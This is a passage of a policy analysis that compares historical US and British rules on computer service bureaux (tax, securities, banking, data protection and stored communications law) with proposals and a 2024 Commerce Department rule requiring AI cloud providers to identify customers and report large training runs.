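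Anthropic is more exposed to Google than most independent bureaux were to IBM. When an independent ran a rented IBM computer on its own premises, IBM learned little beyond the meter reading. Anthropic's work on Google's cloud runs in Google's data centres, as Computech's work ran at the Service Bureau Corporation. The decree did not specify what the Service Bureau Corporation could do with information about a competitor's jobs. The ban on shared employees would have made it harder to pass such information to IBM's salesmen, but a rule under which cloud providers collect more information about developers would need explicit limits on who inside the provider can see it.

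Google's investment in Anthropic makes its incentives harder to predict than IBM's, because IBM had no comparable reason to want independent bureaux to do well. If a regulator delayed one of Anthropic's training runs, Google might gain as a competitor but lose as an investor. Bank-style reporting of suspicious activity relies on the supplier's judgement, which either interest could distort. A duty to report every run above a fixed number of operations would leave Google less to decide, although Google would still count the operations.

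## US rules on regulated firms whose records sat with a bureau

The 1956 decree governed IBM's bureau business mainly for the benefit of competing bureaux. Other US rules dealt with the bureaux' customers. When an employer, a stockbroker or a bank sent its bookkeeping to a bureau, a government agency still had the right to examine the books and needed someone to produce them. The tax authorities held the customer responsible. Securities regulators did the same but also required a written promise from the bureau. Bank regulators could examine the bureau themselves. All three wanted content records, such as ledgers and payrolls, rather than usage records.

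### Tax: the customer stays responsible

Anyone liable for a US federal tax has to keep records that show how much they owe. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), issued *Rev. Proc. 64-12* (1964) as guidelines for firms that did their accounts by machine. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 71-20* (1971) then established that punched cards, magnetic tapes and disks were themselves tax records, so a firm could not print its ledger, wipe the tape and offer an inspector only the printout.

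The IRS's *Revenue Procedure 98-25* (1998) states that using a service bureau or a time-sharing service "does not relieve the taxpayer of its recordkeeping obligations", so an employer still had to answer to inspectors for payroll data held at a bureau. A 1991 version had a similar rule.

The employer also had to show that the entries added up to the totals in its books and the figures on its tax return. The data had to include enough detail about individual transactions for an inspector to find the original documents. The employer had to document how the system worked and what prevented unauthorised changes.

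The procedure also made the taxpayer supply the hardware, software, computer time and staff that the IRS considered necessary to read the records, although an IRS official could agree to use the machine at off-peak hours or to accept another company's equipment. No contract or licence could restrict the agency's access to the system, wherever it was. A bureau whose standard terms kept outsiders away from its computer would therefore have put its customers in breach. The procedure imposed no penalty on the bureau, but the customer risked a formal notice that its records were inadequate, a civil penalty for an inaccurate return and, for wilful failure, prosecution.

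Firms with assets of $10 million or more had to comply. The IRS counted companies under common control as one firm, so four subsidiaries with $3 million each were over the threshold. A smaller firm also had to comply if some of the required information existed only in machine-readable form, if nobody could reasonably check its calculations without a computer, or if the IRS told it to.

An AI rule on the same lines would require the developer to keep a log of each large training run and produce it on request, even if the only copy was on the provider's machines. The developer would also have to reconcile the log with its bills, so a declared run of 10,000 chips for 100 days should match invoices for 24 million chip-hours. The rule on common control would make it harder to evade a compute threshold by splitting a run among subsidiaries. If four subsidiaries shared a run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP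 equally, each would use 8.75 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10^25, but their combined total would exceed it. Four companies with different owners could still split the run this way and each stay below the threshold.

The duty to supply computer time would be much more expensive for a training run. At the $60 an hour that AICPA quoted in 1968, repeating the hospital's fifteen-minute payroll run would have cost $15. Repeating even 1 per cent of the training run would take 240,000 chip-hours and cost $480,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A regulator would probably have to rely mostly on logs and re-run computations only where it already had doubts.

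### Securities: the bureau promises access

Stockbrokers must keep many of their records for three or six years. In 1974 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, stated that a broker that hired a bureau was as responsible for those records as if it kept them itself. This was much like the tax rule, but it did little good when a broker was running out of money. The SEC (2022) noted when it later amended its rules that such brokers' records had not always been available. A bureau might refuse to hand them over because the broker had not paid its fees.

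In September 1977 the SEC adopted Rule 17a-4(i), which covers service bureaux and other outside companies that prepare or keep a broker's required records. *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the current text in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires such a company to file a signed undertaking with the SEC. The company acknowledges that the records belong to the broker and agrees to surrender them promptly when the broker asks. It also agrees to let the SEC examine them during business hours and to supply complete, up-to-date copies on paper. The broker also remains responsible for the records.

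Cloud storage made this promise difficult to keep. Amazon Web Services told the SEC that its customers, unlike a bureau's customers, controlled who could see their content. SIFMA, a securities industry association, explained that brokers often encrypted their files, so the cloud provider could not read or print them. An insurers' group added that some providers refused to accept the liability, and suggested that the SEC relax or drop the requirement.

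The SEC accepted that cloud providers worked differently but still required an undertaking from them, because even a provider that could not read a broker's files owned or operated the servers and could cut off access. Since 2023 a provider has been able to file a different undertaking, to "facilitate within its ability, and not impede or prevent" the SEC's access. In practice it must give an SEC examiner the technical support it would normally give the broker, but it does not have to produce the records itself.

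A provider can use this version only if the broker has "independent access", meaning that the broker can regularly open the records and give them to the SEC without the provider's intervention. The SEC's guide for small firms, *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), gives the example of a broker that must first ask the provider to decrypt its files. That broker lacks independent access, so the provider has to sign the older undertaking.

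FINRA, the industry body that examines most brokers, had found that some contracts still let providers delete a broker's records if the broker stopped paying. In 2022 the SEC said that such terms were inconsistent with its rules, and that a provider that deleted records too early might itself be liable for helping the broker break the rules.

The cloud undertaking would suit the content record of an AI developer renting a cluster, which the developer controls. The provider could promise to keep the files and not to block an inspector. Under confidential computing, it might be able to do little more. Without such a promise, if the developer ran out of money halfway through a training run, the provider might wipe the disks and rent the chips to somebody else.

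The older undertaking fits the usage record better, because the provider creates that record and can read it without help. But under the 1977 wording, the records are the customer's property and the bureau must surrender them on request. A developer that wanted to conceal a training run might well request its logs and then fail to keep them. An AI rule would therefore have to treat the logs as the provider's own records, or at least require the provider to keep a copy.

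### Banking: the regulator examines the bureau

In 1962 Congress considered a bill to help small banks get computers. The House Committee on Banking and Currency's *Bank Service Corporations* (1962) includes a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) estimate that 10,000 of the country's 13,400 banks were small. Computers were too expensive for these banks, and the FDIC feared they would have to join larger ones to survive. The bill let two or more banks invest in a jointly owned company that would sort cheques, calculate interest and prepare statements for them.

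The original bill required the jointly owned company to report to a bank regulator only if a bank had invested more than 10 per cent of its capital and surplus in the company. William McChesney Martin, chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote to the committee in March 1962 that this requirement was too narrow. Some banks already bought processing from commercial data centres in which they owned no shares, and he wanted regulators to be able to examine those centres too. The FDIC made the same request in April. The committee agreed that banks should not escape supervision "by the simple expedient of farming out such functions".

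Under the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 87-856* (1962), known as the Bank Service Corporation Act, a federally examined bank could outsource its bookkeeping only if both the bank and the processor gave the bank's regulator satisfactory assurances that it could examine the work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. A bureau that refused would lose the bank's business, so Congress could subject independent bureaux to examination without licensing them.

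Congress replaced the assurances in 1978. The U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* now makes a processor's work for a bank subject to examination without the processor's agreement. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. The law also covers services for any of the bank's subsidiaries and affiliates that the regulator examines, and it lets regulators issue rules to prevent evasion.

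If this applied to a rented cluster, an examiner could visit the compute provider, compare its job logs with its invoices and test whether its systems counted the chips correctly. That is a considerable advantage over the tax and securities rules, under which the agency mostly has to trust someone else to produce an accurate record. If a developer and its provider both had reasons to understate a run, an examiner would have the best chance of finding out.

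The 30-day notice could come too late for AI training. A month's delay matters little for a bank's processing contract, which may last for years. But if 50,000 chips worked as efficiently as the 10,000 in the example, they would finish the same run in 20 days, so a developer that signed the contract the day the run began could complete it before having to notify anyone. A regulator that wanted to inspect a run in progress would be safer requiring assurances before the work began, as was done in 1962.

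Examination also concentrates confidential information. Lee Loevinger, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, warned in 1962 that competing banks might learn one another's interest rates and charges through a jointly owned company. He suggested forbidding the company to give one bank's information to another, but the Act has no such clause. Two members of the committee, Wright Patman and Henry Gonzalez, doubted that small banks would want even friendly competitors to have access to their business. They also pointed out that banks did not need to own a processing company, because the big computer manufacturers already ran bureaux.

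An examiner who inspected several compute providers would learn the size and timing of training runs at many competing developers, so an AI law would need to restrict how both the examiner and the providers use that information.

### How the three designs differ

| | Tax | Securities | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The customer | The customer and the provider | The customer, with the provider open to examination |
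| What the agency can get from the provider | Whatever the customer arranges | Records, or help in reaching them | An examination of the work itself |
| How the agency learns which provider is involved | It asks the customer | The provider files an undertaking | The customer gives notice within 30 days |
| What an AI version would do best | Make the developer account for all its runs, across providers | Preserve logs and files if the developer fails | Test whether the provider's logs are accurate |

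A government could combine these designs. The SEC already holds the broker responsible and also requires a promise from the bureau, and bank regulators examine both the bank and its processor. For a cooperative developer, the tax design might be enough. It also puts little burden on the provider, and it would apply unchanged if the developer bought its own chips, because the duty doesn't depend on who owns the machine.

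The securities design helps most when the developer is willing to cooperate but cannot, perhaps because it is bankrupt. Examination is more useful when an agency knows who the developer is but doubts what it has been told.

### Developers that are unknown or want to hide

All three designs start with a customer the agency can identify. The 1962 Act covered national banks, banks in the District of Columbia, members of the Federal Reserve System, and banks with federally insured deposits. Each had a federal supervisor, and the Act specified which supervisor was to receive the assurances. Brokers register with the SEC. Most employers file tax returns, which the IRS can compare with their records. An AI developer, by contrast, could rent a cluster before any AI regulator knew the developer existed.

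Suppose a new company rents 10,000 chips for 100 days and falsely tells the provider that it is simulating the weather. Under a rule like the IRS's, the company would have a duty to keep records, but no inspector would know to ask for them. A rule like the cloud undertaking would fail earlier. A provider signing that undertaking must acknowledge that the broker has told it three things, including that the broker is subject to SEC rules on records. A developer that wanted to avoid attention would not tell its provider that it was subject to such rules, so an honest provider might never realise that it had anything to file.

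Examination would also fail, even though the provider's own logs would contain the evidence. Bank regulators can examine a processor's work for a bank because they already examine the bank. If an AI regulator had only the equivalent power, it could inspect the provider's work for developers on its list, but the supposed weather company would not be on it. The examiner might notice a very large job for an unfamiliar customer but lack clear authority to investigate it.

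A developer that the regulator already knows could hide a single run by renting from a second provider under another company's name. The first provider's records would be accurate and its undertaking valid, but neither would cover the hidden run. The developer would give no notice about the second provider, so an examiner would have no reason to go there. The tax design does slightly better here because it covers all of the developer's records rather than those at one provider. An auditor might find the $48 million payment even if the developer left the run out of its logs. A payment to an ordinary-looking consultancy that then rented the chips would be harder to recognise.

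The IRS did get customer lists from one kind of intermediary, reporting agents, which filed tax returns for other businesses. *Rev. Proc. 89-18* (1989) describes an automated file, begun in January 1988, of the clients that had authorised each agent. Under later IRS instructions, an agent had to send in a list of its clients, ordered by employer identification number, and the IRS returned a validated copy. The IRS did this to confirm that the agent was entitled to discuss a client's account and receive copies of notices, and clients had no reason to avoid being listed.

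Compute providers could send a regulator similar lists of their largest customers, with the number of chips each rented and the dates. The regulator could compare these lists with the developers it knew about and ask about any unfamiliar name. The IRS could validate an agent's list because it had its own records of the taxpayers on it. An AI regulator would have no such records for a company created last month to rent chips, so it would have to rely on the provider's knowledge of who owned that company.

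The list would also have to cover every large customer, whether or not a regulator already supervised it, and that would require a duty imposed directly on providers. Banking law comes close to this for processing companies that banks own, which regulators can examine as fully as they examine the main bank investor. Regulators' authority over an independent processor still depends on whose work it is doing.

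## Two 1980s laws on bureaux: British registration and American disclosure limits

In 1984 Britain placed duties directly on computer bureaux, whether or not a regulator already supervised their customers. Two years later the United States restricted what remote computing companies could tell the government about their customers. Legislators in both countries were worried about the privacy of information on other people's computers, and neither law required anyone to measure how much computing took place.

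### Who counted as a bureau in Britain

The *Data Protection Act 1984* covered personal data, meaning information about identifiable living people in a form that a computer could process. An organisation that controlled the contents and use of such data was a "data user". A hospital that decided what went into its payroll was a data user even if a bureau did all the processing.

Under the British law, a person carried on a computer bureau if he had other people's data processed as their agent, which describes full service, or allowed them "the use of equipment in his possession", which describes hourly hire and time-sharing. The definition did not mention a fee, so a company that let a neighbour use its computer for free could have been a bureau. This definition would suit AI compute better than the one in IBM's 1956 decree, which depended on preparing reports for others, because a company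 that rents out a cluster is plainly letting others use its equipment.

The limits of the definition were less clear. An MP asked at what point a bureau came into operation when equipment left its owner's possession for someone else to use. According to *Data Protection* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the minister David Waddington replied that the Data Protection Registrar, who enforced the Act, had not yet given general guidance on this.

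The British wording also fits some resellers poorly. Computech, the New York firm that bought machine time from other bureaux, would have met the first test because it had its customers' data processed for them. A reseller that only passes on access to AI chips has no equipment in its possession, and if its customers run their own jobs, it may not be processing anything as their agent. An AI rule that borrowed the British wording would need to mention resellers explicitly.

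Bureaux had to register only if they handled personal data, so calculating artillery tables or the stresses in pipes did not require registration. The Act also exempted data that an employer held only to pay wages and pensions, or that a business held only for its accounts. A bureau that processed only payrolls like Ford's therefore apparently did not have to register, although payroll had been a staple of the industry.

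A training run might also have fallen outside the Act. The Act counted an operation as processing personal data only if it was done "by reference to the data subject", such as correcting a particular nurse's tax code. Adjusting a model's weights on millions of web pages probably would not qualify, even though those pages name many people.

### What a bureau had to do

A data user's entry in the public register described its data, purposes, sources and likely recipients, and any foreign countries it might send the data to. A bureau's entry contained only its name, address and, if it had one, company number. Bureaux did not have to list their customers, their machines or the hours they sold. An official could have used the register to find a bureau, but would have had to ask the bureau who its customers were.

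Only one of the eight data protection principles in the *Data Protection Act 1984* applied to bureaux. It required appropriate security against unauthorised access, alteration, disclosure and destruction, and against accidental loss. What was appropriate depended partly on the harm a leak could do, where the bureau stored the data and how reliable its staff were. The Registrar could order a bureau to correct a breach and, if an order would not be enough, could strike the bureau off the register. The bureau could not then legally handle personal data for anyone unless an exemption applied. The Registrar therefore had some power over bureaux even though their register entries contained almost no information.

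A bureau also needed a customer's authority before disclosing the customer's personal data. It was an offence to knowingly or recklessly break this rule or run an unregistered bureau. A court could fine the bureau and order related data destroyed, and directors who had consented to the offence or allowed it through neglect were also guilty. People who suffered damage from a leak could claim compensation from the bureau unless it had taken reasonable care. Under the American tax rules, by contrast, only the customer faced penalties for records held at a bureau.

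Despite the disclosure rule, a bureau could hand over data when another law or a court required it. It could also volunteer data to help detect crime or collect tax, if withholding the data was likely to hinder that work. The rule protected only the personal data that customers sent for processing, so it did not stop a bureau from telling the government that an engineering firm had used forty hours of machine time, although the bureau's contract might have.

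The Act did not apply to bureau services provided outside the United Kingdom. If a British firm sent its customer files to a bureau in Dublin, the bureau had no obligations to the Registrar, but the firm still had duties if it used the results in Britain.

### Registration in practice

By March 1986 the Registrar had received about 13,000 applications and thought that about 300,000 data users and bureaux might have to register (Hansard, 1986). At the end of 1987 the register had 135,149 entries, and the Registrar was still processing about 18,000 applications (Hansard, 1988). By then the Registrar considered the first estimate too high and put the shortfall at no more than 100,000. If the shortfall was close to 100,000, about three in five of those who should have applied had done so.

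More than five years later, the proportion was no better. The National Audit Office's *Data Protection Controls and Safeguards* (1993), as reported in Blackhurst's *'Glaring holes' in computer data Act* (1993), found that only 150,000 of the 250,000 data users who should have registered had done so. One in three small companies and one in six large ones did not know about the duty to register. These figures are weak evidence about bureaux in particular, which may have complied better than other firms because handling data was their business.

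Eric Howe, the Registrar, came to think that the register covered too many organisations. Tech Monitor reported that he proposed restricting registration to sensitive areas, which would have cut the number required to register from 180,000 to around 50,000 and eased the burden on small companies. He wanted all data users to follow the data protection principles, whether or not they were registered. The first enforcement notices also concerned how organisations behaved. Three dealt with direct marketing, and the fourth was against the Halifax Building Society, which had failed to give someone information in response to a request.

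A register of compute providers could avoid much of this trouble if it covered only those with enough chips for frontier training, since there are few enough of them for an official to telephone each one. If it covered everyone who let somebody else use an AI chip, officials would probably spend much of their time looking for small firms that had never heard of the register, as happened with the British one.

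### From bureaux to processors

The Data Protection Act 1998 replaced the computer bureau with the "data processor", a person who processes data on behalf of a "data controller", the new name for a data user. Processors did not have to register. The controller had to choose a processor that offered sufficient guarantees about security, and sign a written contract requiring it to act only on the controller's instructions. The customer was responsible for what happened at the bureau, much as under the American tax rules.

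The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gave processors direct duties again. Under Article 30, a processor must keep a record of each controller it works for, the kinds of processing it does for them, any transfers of data outside the EU and, where possible, its security measures. A data protection authority can ask to see this record. Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

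A processor's Article 30 record therefore identifies its customers, which the 1984 register did not. But it does not include how much computing each customer uses, so a cloud provider's record would not show that a developer using 10,000 chips was running a far bigger job than a shop storing its mailing list. The duty to keep the record also covers only personal data, so a provider need not list a customer whose work involves none.

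Article 30 exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records, unless their processing is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data such as health records. Few processors can have benefited, because a business that processes data for a living does so more than occasionally. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and requiring organisations below it to keep records only for processing likely to create a high risk. This would remove the test of whether processing is occasional, so the exemption would cover many more small processors.

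Headcount would be a poor threshold for AI compute. A payroll bureau needed more keypunch operators as it took on more work, so its staff numbers were a rough guide to how much data it handled. A cluster needs far fewer people relative to its revenue, so a provider that earned $48 million from the training run in the earlier example might well have fewer than 250 employees. An exemption for small providers would be safer if it were based on the number of chips they had.

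### Remote computing in American law

The US Congress passed what is now called the Stored Communications Act in October 1986, as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. In its report on the bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that hospitals kept medical files in offsite data banks and that businesses of all sizes sent their records to remote computers for processing. By doing so, a firm might lose its constitutional protection against government searches. The Supreme Court had held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank's customer could not contest the disclosure of records held by the bank, and the committee saw that the same reasoning could apply to records held by a computer company.

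The committee clearly had the successors of the bureaux in mind. It described companies that had developed to serve customers who did not want to process data on their own machines. Some customers used the company's computers "in essentially a time-sharing arrangement", while others sent in information for the company to process. The bill's supporters included IBM, the data-processing company EDS, and ADAPSO, the trade association that had campaigned against banks selling spare computer time.

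The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* (2015) explains that the Act's scope depends largely on which companies it covers. One kind is the provider of a "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines as offering the public "computer storage or processing services" through an electronic communications system. The hospital that sent its time cards to a bureau by truck and the engineers who took their programs to an IBM Datacenter would not have been using such a service. A company that rents AI chips to the public over the internet almost certainly provides one, but a company that builds a data centre for a single developer might not, because it is not clearly serving the public.

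### What a provider may tell the government

The committee explained that a provider could give information such as customer lists and payments to anyone except a government agency. In 2001 Congress added a separate prohibition to the same effect. The U.S. Code (2010) forbids a provider from knowingly divulging a record about a customer "to any governmental entity", which means a U.S. federal, state or local body.

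The Act therefore allows a provider to tell a newspaper or a rival developer how many chips a customer rents, though the provider's contract would normally forbid this. The Act apparently allows the provider to tell a foreign regulator too. But it does not allow the provider to volunteer the same number to a US agency responsible for AI safety.

Under the U.S. Code, a provider may still disclose customer records with the customer's consent, or when it must do so to supply the service or protect its own rights or property. It may also tell a government agency if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. None of these exceptions fits an ordinary training run, however large. If the provider serving the supposed weather company noticed that the job looked like AI training, it could question the customer or stop serving it, but suspicion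 alone would not entitle it to call a regulator.

An agency that already suspects something can demand records, and the U.S. Code sets different requirements for different kinds:

| Record | What a US agency can use to get it |
|---|---|
| Name, address, and method and source of payment | Subpoena |
| Session times, length of service and types of service | Subpoena |
| Number of chips and their utilisation | Probably a court order or a warrant |
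| Programs, data and results | Warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer |

A subpoena is a formal demand for evidence. A grand jury or a court can issue one, but an agency can do so only if a statute gives it the power. The agency does not have to tell the customer that it has asked for identity or usage records.

A subpoena would be enough to identify the customer but probably not to measure a training run. Session times would give the active time, and the type of service might reveal the model of chip and so its speed. But the list of records available by subpoena does not include utilisation or the number of chips. An agency that knew only that a customer had used a certain chip for 100 days could not tell whether the customer had used 10 chips or 10,000. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, the total would be 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP for 10 chips and 3.5 × 10^25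 FLOP for 10,000.

To get the rest by court order, the agency would have to give specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant to "an ongoing criminal investigation". A warrant also requires evidence of a crime. Training a large model is not a crime in itself, so a regulator that only wanted to check whether a run had crossed a reporting threshold might not qualify for either the order or the warrant.

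### Preservation requests

A government agency can also require a provider to preserve records while the agency seeks a court order or other legal process. The provider must keep them for 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90. The agency does not need a judge's approval to make the request, but the request does not give it access to the records.

The 1986 law also set out a more elaborate procedure for obtaining content. According to the committee's report, an agency with a subpoena or court order could make the provider copy the customer's files within two business days, without first telling the customer. The agency then had to notify the customer, who had 14 days to object, though the agency could get permission to delay the notice.

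These powers would help against a developer that tried to delete its logs after a training run. A later section of the U.S. Code makes a provider preserve and disclose records under its control, even if it stores them outside the United States. But a preservation request covers only what the provider already has, so a provider that never logged utilisation would have no utilisation records to preserve. The agency must also know which provider to ask.

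### How a reporting duty could work

Any law requiring AI cloud providers to report their largest customers would have to address the Stored Communications Act, which would otherwise be an obstacle. The cleanest solution would be for Congress to add an exception to the Act, as it has for the sexual exploitation of children. Providers must report such exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Act lets them hand over customer records in connection with those reports.

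An exception for compute could list what a provider should report, such as the customer's name and owners, the type and number of chips, the dates and the estimated number of operations, while programs and data would stay protected. If Congress put the exception in the same chapter of the code, the chapter would also protect providers from lawsuits over disclosures it authorises. Without that protection, a customer could sue a provider that knowingly broke the rules. Under the remedy the committee described in 1986, the customer could recover its losses and any profit the provider had made from the breach.

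A regulation would be a riskier way to impose the duty, because an agency cannot amend a statute. If the customer-identification rule that the US government proposed in 2024 had required reports that the Stored Communications Act forbids, lawyers would have had to argue over whether the law authorising the rule overrode the Act. Banks do not face this problem, because the Right to Financial Privacy Act, on which the committee modelled its limits, restricts government access to bank records but not the reports that other federal laws and rules require. The British Act of 1984 also let bureaux disclose whatever another law required. The Stored Communications Act has no such general exception, so anyone who copies customer checks from American banking law will also have to copy its exception for required reports.

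Consent is the quickest alternative because it needs no new law. A provider could require any customer renting more than a certain number of chips to agree in the contract that the provider may report the rental to the government. The agreement would bind a customer that later lied about its work. But a developer that wanted secrecy would look for a provider without this term, so the government would eventually have to require it of all providers, and a customer might then argue that it had never really consented.

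The government could also put the duty on developers, as the tax rules do with employers. The Act would not prevent this, because it restricts providers, not their customers. But to check a developer's reports against its provider's records, officials would still need a legal power strong enough to obtain the number of chips.

Finally, providers could report to a private body set up by the industry, since the Act lets them give customer records to anyone outside government. That body might then pass on what it learned to the government. But if the government had created the body or told it what to collect, a court might well treat reporting to it as reporting to the government. The arrangement would also be at odds with the Act's purpose, which was to make officials follow a legal procedure before they looked at a customer's records.

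The committee's concern still applies to AI developers' programs and data, much more than to the size of their training runs. A report that a company used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP reveals no personal information, such as medical histories. The figure could still be commercially valuable, but the Act does little to protect it, since a provider may give it to a competitor.

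## Proposals to make AI cloud providers check their customers

In 2023 no US law required cloud providers to verify who was renting their AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed such a requirement that year, but only for the largest customers. In 2024 the US Commerce Department and California's legislature drew up their own plans, which differed considerably on which customers a provider should check.

### Checks for the largest customers

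Egan and Heim wanted the checks to start at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which reportedly cost about $50 million to train. Outside estimates of that training run are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the earlier example of 10,000 chips for 100 days would exceed the threshold. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if better algorithms made powerful models cheaper to train or raise it if society became better at coping with them.

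A provider cannot always tell in advance that a customer will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested tracking each customer's running total of compute, sending warnings at perhaps 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and cutting off any customer that reached it without completing the checks. The example run adds about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the warnings would come on days 29 and 47 and the cut-off on day 58. They expected few such cases. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, and they thought most customers would be either well above the threshold or well below it.

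The provider would identify the customer company, its directors and its beneficial owners. Egan and Heim took their definition of a beneficial owner from US financial rules, which include anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company or has substantial control over it. For each of these people the provider would record the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. It would then check the information against government registries.

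The customer would also have to say in general terms what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would check anyone the customer sublet to. The provider would keep monitoring the pattern of use, in case a customer that had said it was only running a finished model appeared to be training a new one.

The provider would keep most of this information. It would report customers to a new unit in the Commerce Department only if they matched a "high-risk" profile. Customers could match the profile by being on a US sanctions or export-control list, having strong links to a country of concern, having unexplained funding, or requesting much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models. A well-known American developer could therefore match it just by planning a record-breaking training run.

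Egan and Heim were less sure how the government would catch a provider that ignored the rules, since providers know far more about their machines than officials do. They suggested rewards for whistleblowers, spot checks and substantial fines. The early history of bank reporting shows why they included fines. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks reported much more, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

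### From keeping records to stopping a training run

Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers. As record keepers, providers would retain usage data and hand it over when the law required. As verifiers, they would compare a developer's declarations with how it had used the machines. For example, if a developer said it had trained several small models, each below a reporting threshold, the provider would check whether the pattern of chip use fitted that claim.

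Providers would also enforce the rules. A provider could refuse to start a very large job until the developer proved that it had notified the government, or slow or stop a job during an investigation. This would be technically easy, since providers already close accounts for breaches of their terms of service. But in 2024 no US authority explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model on the grounds that somebody might misuse it later.

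These roles depend on data that varies widely in reliability. Customers can fake much of what they tell a provider about themselves, including names, addresses and the apparent location of their computers. But Heim and colleagues judged it very difficult or impossible to falsify the type of hardware a customer rents and the hours it uses, because the provider itself measures both to prepare the bill. Power consumption, network traffic and chip utilisation fall between these extremes. A customer could disguise them by changing how its job runs, but the job would probably run more slowly.

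### Recognising and measuring a training run

In 2024 a frontier training run looked fairly distinctive from outside because it used tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six large and small providers and learned that they often already collected this kind of usage and traffic data to improve their services.

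Their main evidence that software can recognise such patterns comes from more than 3,000 jobs recorded on a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Classifiers trained on these records could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. But in experiments like this, researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware and probably with more uniform software than real customers use. No one running the jobs was trying to hide anything.

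Even 95 per cent accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a year and ten of them are frontier training runs. A classifier that was right about 95 per cent of each kind would catch nine or ten of the training runs, but it would also flag about 50 other jobs. If the provider reported all 60 or so to a regulator, most of the reports would be wrong. Heim and colleagues recommended that customers declare what they were doing and that staff follow up the doubtful cases, which seems feasible for 60 jobs a year.

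The patterns also change as training methods do. Developers now spend much more of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A finished model also produces answers for its users, so this part of training looks more like ordinary use than the steady workload of 2024 did. A provider would have to keep retraining its classifier, and test results from 2024 are weak evidence of how well a classifier would work today.

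Measuring the size of a job is easier. A provider can read on-chip counters that record the operations performed, or estimate the total from data movement and power use, instead of assuming a utilisation rate.

Without such readings, an estimate can be far off. Heim and colleagues calculated that reaching 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. But an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that speed and utilisation, 60,000 of them would do nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. A provider that looked only for customers with at least 60,000 chips could miss a run well over the threshold.

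A customer's total use gives only an upper limit on the size of any single run. Egan and Heim noted that developers experiment and refine their work, so total use may be two to four times what the final training run needs. If the customer in the example used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP altogether, its largest run might have taken between about 0.9 and 1.75 × 10^25, so the bill alone would not show whether the run crossed a threshold of 10^25. This hardly matters for deciding whom to check, because a provider can check anyone whose total is high enough, but it matters more if the law attaches duties to a single run.

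### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department first took up customer checks to deal with foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, using them for an attack and quickly moving to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that kept no record of who they were. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the department to write rules on identifying foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended the planned rules to resellers and large training runs.

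The department published its plan for both in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have covered US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. This definition would have fitted a service bureau that sold machine hours to customers with their own programs, but not a full-service payroll bureau, whose customers ran no software.

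The law firm Simpson Thacher's memorandum *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing “Know Your Customer” and Reporting Requirements* (2024) describes the checks in the proposed rule. A provider would first have to find out whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If any were not, the provider would have to record and verify the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. This would apply to every foreign customer, including one that rented a single small server.

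The supposed weather company from the earlier example would have passed easily if its owners were American. Egan and Heim's scheme would at least have required it to describe its project and funding.

A provider that could not verify a customer's identity would have had to follow a set procedure, which might mean refusing to open an account, or monitoring the account more closely while trying again to verify the customer. It would have kept its records of the checks for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*. That is a short time for tracing a developer after something goes wrong, because a developer could train a model, close its account and sell access to the model for three years, by which time the provider might have deleted the developer's details.

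Under the proposal, an American reseller counted as a provider and had the same duties. A foreign reseller had to run its own customer identification programme, and the US provider had to make sure that it did. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, a provider would have had to take steps to close the account of a foreign reseller that had no such programme or had made no good-faith effort to prevent abuse. In some circumstances, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Nobody could have made Computech reveal its customers in this way when it bought time from the Service Bureau Corporation.

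Providers and foreign resellers would also have had to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have been due within 15 days of the deal or of the provider learning about it, and ignoring obvious signs would not have excused a provider. According to Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, the report would have included the expected amount of compute, the start and finish dates, information about the model, and the customer's security practices and past breaches. Most of this would have had to come from the customer, since a provider has no easy way to find out how well a developer protects its weights.

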